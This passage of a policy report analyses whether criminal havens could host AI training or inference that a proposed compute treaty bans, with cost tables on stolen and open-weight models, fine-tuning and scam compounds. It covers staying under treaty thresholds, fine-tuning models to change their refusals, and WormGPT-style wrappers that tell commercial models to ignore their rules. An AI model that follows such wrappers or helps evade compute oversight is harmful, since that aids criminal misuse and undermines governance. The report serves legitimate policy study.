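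At the treaty limit, the remaining obstacles are much smaller. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which a few lorries could carry away. A $50 million site would cost less than a scam compound of 1,000 workers takes in over five months, at the average income estimated earlier. If the group took three months to install the chips and one to train, its chance of losing protection in that time would be about 11%, even at a 30% yearly risk. Even if it recovered none of the $50 million, its average loss would be about $5.6 million.

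The group would still need people who could train a model, but a run this small would not need most of the scarce, fixed inputs that make havens unsuitable for frontier training. The group's main problem would be the law, and havens appeal mainly because they offer protection from it.

### Spreading a run over several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates what this would cost a large American company. Its example is a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity.

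The sites would combine their results about every five seconds over dedicated fibre-optic cables. Each exchange would take at most a quarter of a second, and together they would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The 4,800-kilometre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Distance alone adds little to the cost of a very large run. But splitting the run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and the smallest site in Epoch AI's example would use 15 times the power Thailand supplied to the border areas. A haven group would also need a power supply, a maintenance crew and a willing host at every site, as well as permission to lay cables between the sites.

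Some companies avoid the cost of dedicated cables by training over the ordinary internet, but their runs have been far smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest conventional runs. These runs have grown about 20-fold a year, and would catch up in roughly five and a half years if they and conventional runs kept growing at their current rates. Epoch AI doubts they will do so this decade, because the companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

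The slower connections also waste computing, because a model learns less from the same amount of work when sites combine their results less often. Splitting a run across eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that held at the frontier, a developer that spread the largest run of 2026 over eight sites would need 450,000 chips instead of 300,000 to finish in the same time, at an extra cost of $7.5 billion. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing.

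These networks are already large enough for a run at the treaty limit. The biggest one Epoch AI found in late 2025 could perform 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days.

### How fast the computing requirement falls

The computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it. They usually measure it by finding models that reach about the same test score with less and less training compute. Some instead fit a statistical model to the scores, sizes and release dates of many AI models.

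Their results differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put the fall at roughly threefold or fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a newer method that combines many tests into one scale, and gives higher estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest central estimate of these is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work.

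For each rate, the table shows how long after a model's release a developer could match it with a training run at the treaty limit if that rate continued.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years to match GPT-5 with 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to match the largest model of 2026 with 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 1.8 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, a developer could match GPT-5 in December 2026 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. That would take 2,000 chips and 2.6 megawatts instead of 15,400 chips and 20 megawatts. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, matching GPT-5 would still take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 3,600 chips running for four months.

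These rates are uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so some estimates depend on only a handful of models. Developers also tune models to do well on the tests, which can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI reports one criticism that growth could really be up to nine times slower than a leading paper calculated.

Some of the savings also depend on a stronger model already existing. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation could let a group catch up with an existing model using much less compute, but probably not overtake it. A haven group would also need the right data, on which the leading companies spend billions of dollars. The treaty's limit will therefore probably hold back new levels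 of capability for longer than the table suggests, while levels that developers have already reached become inexpensive to match.

### Whether a ban would slow the fall

A ban on large runs might slow algorithmic progress even if research stayed legal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from making runs larger. Some improvements save more computing in a large run than in a small one. In the paper's tests, a modern transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

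On this account, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two such improvements, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results imply that the compute needed for a given capability would fall only about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, it would take more than five years before a model as capable as GPT-5 could be trained within the treaty limit. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate assumes that the pattern holds for runs 100,000 times larger.

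Other evidence suggests that researchers could make substantial progress with little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. About half would have been possible if each research team had been limited to eight H100s, or to the computing used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine took almost no computing, although testing them sometimes required many chips at once.

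*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that combining improvements that help at any scale made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient.

Barnett's count may understate the computing that research requires, because it covers published successes and leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing on larger models. The computing used to develop a typical improvement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and the treaty's limits would affect research much more. But researchers with less hardware would probably look for ideas that need less computing, so a cap seems likely to slow progress without stopping it.

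For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. A single discovery could still undo years of enforcement. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

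Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that research limits would be hard to enforce if researchers moved to countries that are difficult to monitor. A criminal haven could be such a place, and it would suit a small research team much better than a frontier training site. The team's main assets would be its people and files, and the team might need only a server or two. It would still have to persuade good researchers to live there, and its host might have little interest in protecting work that brought in no money. AI systems that could do the research would remove much of the recruitment problem, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once such systems exist.

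If the research continued, governments would have to keep lowering the training limit to hold back the same capabilities. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for those capabilities falls tenfold a year, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² within two years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in 18 days. Governments would then have to control hardware worth about $500,000, and a haven's lack of electricity would not prevent the training.

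## Running and fine-tuning stolen or open models

A group that only wants to use a powerful model can skip training. In April 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. GPT-5 scores 150.0, so the two are about equal given the margin of error. A GPT-5-sized training run would take about 15,400 H100 chips for four months. Kimi K2.6 runs on eight slightly newer chips, according to *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from the vLLM project, which develops a free program for running AI models.

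Most of the obstacles to frontier training disappear once a model exists, because the developer has already paid for the chips, electricity and engineers, and the resulting file of weights costs almost nothing to copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone with the weights also needs the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought an outsider might be able to work it out from the weights.

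Scher and colleagues want governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, partly because governments would also have to control inference if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running. That would take more invasive measures than their draft treaty contains.

### Hardware for one copy

A server normally keeps a model's weights in its chips' memory. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, which gives a standard server of eight chips 1,128 gigabytes, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. The trillion-weight model would leave 128 gigabytes of that for the text it is working on.

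Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, which would need two servers. Moonshot also publishes a version with weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte. This version takes up 594 gigabytes and needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, but its answers may be slightly less accurate.

Such a server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. A diesel generator could power it on about 65 litres a day, slightly more than a car's tank holds. At the price in the EarthMade smuggling case, a server costs about $281,000. Even if a group had a 30% chance of losing it each year and could recover nothing, the expected loss would be only about $84,000 a year. If the group did lose the server, it could load a copy of the same file onto another one.

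Larger open models need more hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured its files at 1,561 gigabytes even in a four-bit format. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips and needs at least 16 B200s. One set-up in Nvidia's *Kimi K3* uses 32 H200s across four servers. Hyperstack ran the model on rented chips for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day.

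Both models are "mixtures of experts", which means they use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different weights.

A stolen closed model could be larger still. Companies rarely disclose how large these models are, but RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. If a stolen model had ten trillion weights at one byte each, a group would need nine H200 servers just to hold it and perhaps twelve to run it comfortably. Twelve servers would cost about $3.4 million, draw 120 kilowatts and still fit in one room.

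The thief might have more trouble with the software. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the model's unusual design violated most of the assumptions built into programs for running AI models, so the developers of those programs worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to adapt them before the release. Nobody would do this for a thief, who would have to write similar software or steal the company's own.

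### Hardware for thousands of agents

One server can handle many requests at once because its chips can serve several users each time they read the model's weights from memory. The settings that answer one user fastest produce less text in total, so operators have to choose between speed and volume. For a single user, vLLM's developers got 370 tokens a second from Kimi K3 on 16 chips.

Once a server is full, the hardware grows in proportion to use:

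Servers = agents × tokens per second for each agent ÷ tokens per second for each server

The table assumes that a trillion-weight model produces 2,000 tokens a second on each eight-chip server and that each agent continuously uses 50 tokens a second, so a server could run 40 agents. A server's actual output could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model, the length of the text and how long users will wait.

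| Agents working at once | Servers | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 1 | 8 | 10 kW | $0.3 million |
| 1,000 | 25 | 200 | 250 kW | $7 million |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 2.5 MW | $70 million |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 25 MW | $700 million |

Running 100,000 agents would take more chips than a GPT-5-sized training run, and more power than Thailand once sold to the five border areas of Myanmar. A group selling AI services on that scale would face many of the same problems as a developer training a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). A setup that large makes more sense for a company with many customers than for a group running one copy.

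Even at that scale, inference is more like bitcoin mining than pretraining. Each server or small group of servers works independently, so the owner can start with one, add more as money comes in, and spread them over several places. A power cut at one location interrupts only the agents running there.

The draft treaty would allow a single H200 server outside a declared site, because the server has less computing power and memory than the limit of 16 H100s. Kimi K3 would not fit within that limit's 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who wanted to run it entirely on AI chips would need a declared site. As models grow, a limit designed to prevent secret training would also restrict some inference.

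### Evidence of weight theft

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect model weights. Its report sorts attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states' most important operations, and defines a security level for each. Cybercrime syndicates fall in the third category. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) compares the measures needed at the fifth level with those that protect nuclear weapons. It also reports that Google described Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", one level below what RAND considers necessary against a criminal syndicate. Google may have improved its security since then.

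*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a later assessment by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that drew on 21 experts, concludes that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. But weights are in one way easier to protect than other secrets, because they are too large to memorise. An engineer can take an idea to another company in their head, but taking the weights could mean moving a terabyte of data, which is difficult to do unnoticed.

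RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, leaks of leading models by early 2024. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both leaks reportedly came from people with authorised access, so they are little evidence of whether a ransomware group could break in and steal a closed model.

Other known incidents exposed less than the model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, but using a model through someone else's account doesn't let a person download its weights.

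There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2026. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, according to IAPS. It also notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a 2023 break-in because it thought the hacker was acting alone.

Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). When a company releases a distilled model for free, a stolen copy of the original is worth less.

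### What a thief gains over a free download

Running a stolen model benefits a thief only to the extent that it is more capable than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download for free and run without the developer's monitoring. A thief could also demand a ransom for keeping the weights private, and a ransomware group might find that more profitable than running the model.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was about as capable overall as a GPT model released six months earlier.

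The choice of tests explains part of the difference between estimates. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions may end up in a model's training data, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the lag a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

Hacking is the skill most relevant to a ransomware group. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier at hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months.

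A few months can make a large practical difference. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, while Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A group that needed to finish such an attack might value a stolen model highly. For easier targets, the group could use a free model, since the British and American institutes judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once given access.

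The free models also cost less to use. AISI compared the cost of using 100 million tokens in its simulated networks at the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost about $85, GLM-5.2 about $46 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $1.19. A group could spend the savings on more attempts, which might make up for some of the difference in ability.

The gain from stealing a model shrinks as developers release better open models. The table uses Epoch AI's index to show how that gain would have changed for a thief who took GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5.

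| Date | A leading free download | Its score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 145.8 | 4.2 points |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 3.5 points |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1.8 points |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | none |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, but the lead was probably gone within about eight months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year, after which a user may not need a server.

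A thief who took a model before its release would gain more. Delaney and Acharya note that companies test new models internally for months, and may keep the most useful ones to themselves. If L is the lag of open models in months, m the months between the theft and the planned release, and d the months the thief needs to get the model working, then

Months of advantage = L + m − d

If the lag were eight months, the theft happened three months before release and preparation took one month, the thief would have a ten-month lead. If the lag were four months and the theft happened on release day, the same preparation would leave a lead of only three months. The lead could be even longer than ten months if a company never released its best model.

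A training ban would change this calculation by slowing the release of better free models. At the slowest rate of progress considered earlier, developers would need more than six years to match the largest model of 2026 within the draft treaty's limit. If the companies kept such a model private when the ban began, stealing it could give a group an advantage for years. Securing existing weights would therefore matter more under a ban than it does now.

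### What fine-tuning costs and changes

Fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses little data. The table applies the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token to a model like Kimi K2.6, counting only the 32 billion weights the model uses for each token. The times assume that an eight-chip server performs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Real runs would probably take longer.

| Type of training | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time on one server |
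|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuning run | 10 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 10 minutes |
| Large fine-tuning run | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 17 hours |
| Continued pretraining of Kimi K2.6 | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 29 years |

Memory is often a bigger problem than computing time. Standard training methods store several extra numbers for each weight, so they need about 16 bytes of memory per weight. A trillion-weight model would need 16 terabytes, or about 15 H200 servers. A common alternative leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. One or two servers may then be enough.

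A small fine-tuning run mainly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. It can teach the model a company's writing style, a fixed format for reports or the steps of a specialised task. It can also change which requests the model refuses. AISI says developers can't restore a model's safeguards once the weights are public. With enough examples, fine-tuning can improve performance in a narrow field, though the model may get worse at other things.

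Fine-tuning is much less useful for adding broad knowledge or general reasoning ability. A fine-tuning dataset of ten million tokens is less than a millionth the size of the data used in Kimi K2.6's continued pretraining. A group can't expect to turn a weak model into a frontier model with a few thousand examples, so it would do better to download a stronger one. Suitable examples can also be hard to get. A scam group has plenty of chat logs, but few groups have reliable data on difficult scientific or engineering work.

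### Large reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement learning makes fine-tuning much harder to distinguish from developing a new model. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes successful approaches more likely. This works well for code and mathematics because software can check the answers. Nobody has to write a solution to every problem, so a developer with enough problems and chips can keep training the model for a long time.

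Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training, the training done after pretraining, can add to a model. The company said in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In July, CAISI had found GLM-5.2 weaker at hacking than GPT-5.5. A month later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

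Z.ai has experienced researchers, so an ordinary criminal group probably couldn't repeat what it did. But some of the tools are free. LMSYS, for example, had reinforcement-learning software ready for Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights.

A large run of this kind needs more than one server. If a group has a model like Kimi K2.6 make 10 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, generating them takes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and training on them takes about 3.8 × 10²², or roughly 5 × 10²² in total. At the 2,000 tokens a second per server assumed earlier, 25 servers would need about 46 days to generate the attempts and less than a week to train on them. The servers would cost about $7 million, which is expensive for a small gang but much less than the $50 million site needed for even the smallest pretraining run considered earlier.

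The group could also spread much of the work over several places, because the servers writing the attempts only need updated weights from time to time. To an outsider, most of the computing would look like ordinary inference.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP on any model that existed before the agreement they propose. The limit covers ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need the same approval as pretraining runs of that size. They accept that governments can't stop people from using weights already made public, but think governments can feasibly prevent large modifications.

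For a model like Kimi K2.6, ordinary fine-tuning would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 520 billion tokens. The small run in the table uses about 1/50,000 of that computing, so the treaty would not restrict it. The reinforcement learning example would use about half the permitted maximum and would need approval. Its 25 servers would also have to be at a declared site.

The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s, and a group with only those chips would need about six months to reach 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice, since the draft doesn't require them to monitor clusters that small. Scher and colleagues worry that a new method could get much more out of fine-tuning or inference, possibly with little warning. A limit of 10²³ FLOP might then allow changes to a model that now take a far larger run.

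## What a haven adds once the model already exists

A group can run a leading open-weight model on one eight-chip server, which draws about 10 kilowatts. It could put that server in a militia's territory, but it could also put it in a workshop in an ordinary city or rent one from a cloud company. A haven helps only if it offers something these alternatives lack. Most criminals who use AI don't seem to need a haven yet, because they use the same commercial services as everyone else or download free models.

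### How criminals get AI

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the attackers use widely available hacking frameworks, programs that let AI agents search a network for weaknesses and exploit them. Companies originally used these to test their own defences. The attackers pair them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. They can do either without owning an AI chip, because many cloud companies run open models for customers.

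The NCSC named Artex as the framework getting the most attention, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The attacks were fast and persistent but exploited no new kinds of weakness, and defenders could detect them easily.

Forum discussions also suggest that criminals prefer ordinary AI products. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read over 3,000 of them closely. Forum members mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate AI. Skilled members used chatbots as coding aids, while beginners often got more from ready-made scripts. Some threads offered OpenAI credit for resale.

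Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had disrupted cybercrime very little so far. That may be out of date, because even their later sample ended in July 2026, before the rise the NCSC noticed. They also studied forum users rather than serious organised crime groups. Still, their evidence on where criminals get AI broadly agrees with the NCSC's.

Products sold as criminal AI seem to matter less than their publicity suggests. Developers advertised them on most major forums until late 2024, but even the best known, WormGPT, never appeared in 25 or more threads at a time. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three forums and found only 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted ready-made applications, some advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021. In the other 12, users explained how to build something similar on a private machine.

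Some of these products pass the customer's prompts to another company's model, with added instructions telling the model to ignore its rules. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found a version of WormGPT that used xAI's Grok in this way. A haven would do little for the seller of that version, whose business would end if xAI closed the account.

AI companies' reports can't show how common each source is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring.

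### What each option protects

| Where the model runs | Shelter for people | Shelter for machines | Shelter for money | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused or resold account | A false name | None, because the AI company can close the account | None | When the company notices heavy or plainly criminal use |
| Ordinary rented servers | A false company | None, but the group has no hardware to lose | None | At dozens of servers, if the provider checks its customers |
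| Privately owned machines | None | Secrecy | None | At a few hundred kilowatts in most buildings |
| Bulletproof host | Some anonymity | The host ignores complaints and may move the customer | Some hosts take cryptocurrency, but they don't launder it | At more than a few AI servers, which such hosts would struggle to supply |
| Safe haven | Police who won't arrest them | Protection from local police | Banks, exchanges or casinos that take the proceeds | When the host changes sides, or the site needs too much power |

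An account is the cheapest option and the easiest to replace. It suits a gang that wants help with code or messages, but not one that needs to change a model's weights or keep the same model for months without anyone watching.

Renting a server gives the group that control. Running Kimi K3 on rented chips costs about $46,000 for 30 days, less than a quarter of what the ransomware group Black Basta collected from its average victim. A provider that rents out a whole server can usually see how busy it is, but not what the model is writing. Providers ask more questions about larger orders, and the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for some of them.

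A group that owns its machines has no provider to answer to. An American house with a large electrical connection can supply up to 48 kilowatts, enough for three or four servers and their cooling. A small industrial unit might hold 25 servers, which could run about 1,000 agents at once. If the police found those servers, the group would lose roughly $7 million of hardware. Much larger electrical loads can be kept secret where enforcement is poor, as with the illegal miners in Thailand, who took about 27 megawatts from the national grid.

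Early bulletproof hosts kept physical servers in countries with weak cybercrime laws, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). Criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers, which are small shares of a cloud company's machines, and switch to new ones after a seizure. This ability to move has replaced much of the protection of a friendly jurisdiction.

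An AI service is harder to move. Copying the 594 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 over a one-gigabit connection takes about 80 minutes, which most customers would tolerate. But the new server needs eight of the world's most sought-after chips, whereas almost any machine can host a ransomware group's website. A bulletproof host that offered AI servers would have to either rent them from companies that watch such equipment closely or buy them for about $281,000 each.

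The alternatives do little to protect people or money. A gang leader who rents a server in Frankfurt still needs a safe place to live and a way to cash out the ransom. These needs give ransomware leaders a good reason to stay in Russia, but they don't affect where the model runs.

### How long bulletproof hosts last

| Service | Action | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aeza | US sanctions, July 2025 | Russia also acted against executives linked to the company |
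| Media Land | US, British and Australian sanctions, November 2025 | Its operator's main service collapsed in April 2026 |
| First VPN Service | European police took down its infrastructure in May 2026; US sanctions followed in July | Authorities removed its servers |
| Virtualine | The United States seized its main web domain, October 2026 | It was still hosting at least one criminal site |

First VPN Service sold hidden internet connections rather than hosting. It belongs in the table because ransomware groups used it to hide their origins and manage stolen data, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

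Virtualine shows how much a host will do to keep its customers online. In March 2026 it advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who had attracted an official police request. Under the plan, it would move their servers to an unconnected shell company and switch them back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). Virtualine also kept one criminal forum online despite notices from police in three countries.

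Virtualine had also become important to the criminal economy. It received almost a fifth of the criminal money that the research firm TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts that year, according to Kapko (2026) in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*. A Russian drug marketplace made nearly 44% of the direct payments, and ransomware groups made nearly 5%. TRM Labs cautioned that losing a domain makes a service harder to find but doesn't prove that its operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers.

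Media Land's operator, Alexander Volosovik, lost more. His service went down in late April 2026, and his regular customers left. Intel 471 has known his identity since 2017, so he had been in business for at least nine years. A Russian court record from April 2026 shows that he was appealing against house arrest in Moscow in a case about illegal payment instruments and financial fraud. Nothing in the record suggests that foreign sanctions caused the case.

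In July, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians, including Volosovik, over attacks on victims in 21 states. Richland Source's *Russian natives indicted in Ohio court for international cybercrimes* (2026) puts the losses at $62 million. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so Volosovik is fairly safe from an Ohio court as long as he stays in Russia. But the ban didn't protect him from Russian police, who can act against a hosting provider for their own reasons.

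A good bulletproof host may be at least as durable as a good haven, since Shwe Kokko has also lasted about nine years. Famous hosts and compounds are the ones that survived long enough to become known. A host's customers can also accept more risk than a data centre owner, because they rent. When Volosovik's service failed, its customers lost some days of work and had to find another host, of which TRM Labs tracks dozens.

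### How a ban would change the comparison

A ban on large training runs would not by itself stop a cloud company from selling access to an open model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would still affect criminals who run models themselves, because it requires owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. If governments also made cloud providers verify their customers and check what large workloads were for, criminals would find it much harder to rent computing power.

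A haven would do little for a gang with one server, which would be under that limit and could hide a second server in another building. Protected machines would be most valuable to anyone who wanted to run hundreds or thousands of chips for years. The earlier example of 10,000 agents working at once needed 250 servers, or 2,000 chips. In a law-abiding city, the owner of such a service would need a factory-sized grid connection and a convincing explanation for it.

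A haven could support such a site. Diesel generators supplying 2.5 megawatts would need one tanker lorry of fuel about every two days. That fuel would cost $12.5 million a year at the prices around Myawaddy after the 2025 fuel ban. The site would use less than a quarter as many chips as the alleged EarthMade smuggling scheme involved.

Protection would still be expensive. The table uses Epoch AI's yearly factor for servers, a 30% yearly chance of losing protection and an 80% loss if that happens. It leaves out cooling, buildings, staff and payments to the host.

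| Yearly cost of 250 servers | Lawful site in the United States | Haven, with chips at 1.5 to 2 times the legal price |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $17 million | $25 million to $34 million |
| Expected loss from withdrawal | none | $25 million to $34 million |
| Electricity or fuel | $2 million | $12.5 million |
| Total | $19 million | $63 million to $80 million |

If the servers ran constantly at the 2,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, they would produce about 16 trillion tokens a year. The haven's cost would then be $4 to $5 per million tokens, compared with a little over $1 at the lawful site. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so a ransomware group could easily afford the higher price if lawful companies refused to serve it.

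Few gangs would need 10,000 agents, so the most likely owner would be someone who sold computing to many gangs, much as the owners of scam compounds rent out space. The owner would face a smaller hold-up problem than a frontier developer, because they could start with a few servers and earn income from the first month. But all the customers would depend on one site, and seized payment records could expose them all.

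Such a site could also train models. With fast enough connections between its servers, 2,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in about two weeks. Its owner could pay for the hardware with income from ordinary inference, then exceed the limit by training for longer. A haven that attracted criminal inference could therefore become a place for small banned training runs, even though nobody would have built a site there for that purpose alone.

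This is the best case for the companion claim, but it depends on other countries enforcing their checks effectively. If one ordinary country let its data centres skip the checks, groups could rent there under false names instead of paying three or four times as much for a militia's protection.

### AI in scam compounds

Scam compounds already use AI every day. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, mostly trafficking survivors but also managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship with someone over weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

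From late 2024 the interviewers asked about AI, and all 34 people they asked reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty said workers reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Workers pasted in messages and asked for a translation, a better tone or a reply that suited the conversation. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The interviewers found people through charities and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent every compound, but the unanimous reports of daily use are hard to dismiss.

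Much of the remaining work looks easy to automate. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust with them, largely by following scripts. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. Gressel and colleagues found early trials in which one worker used AI to talk to several victims at once, but no scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

They also tested whether AI could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the agent more.

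The experiment was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than experienced scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, and neither asked for money. But the models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

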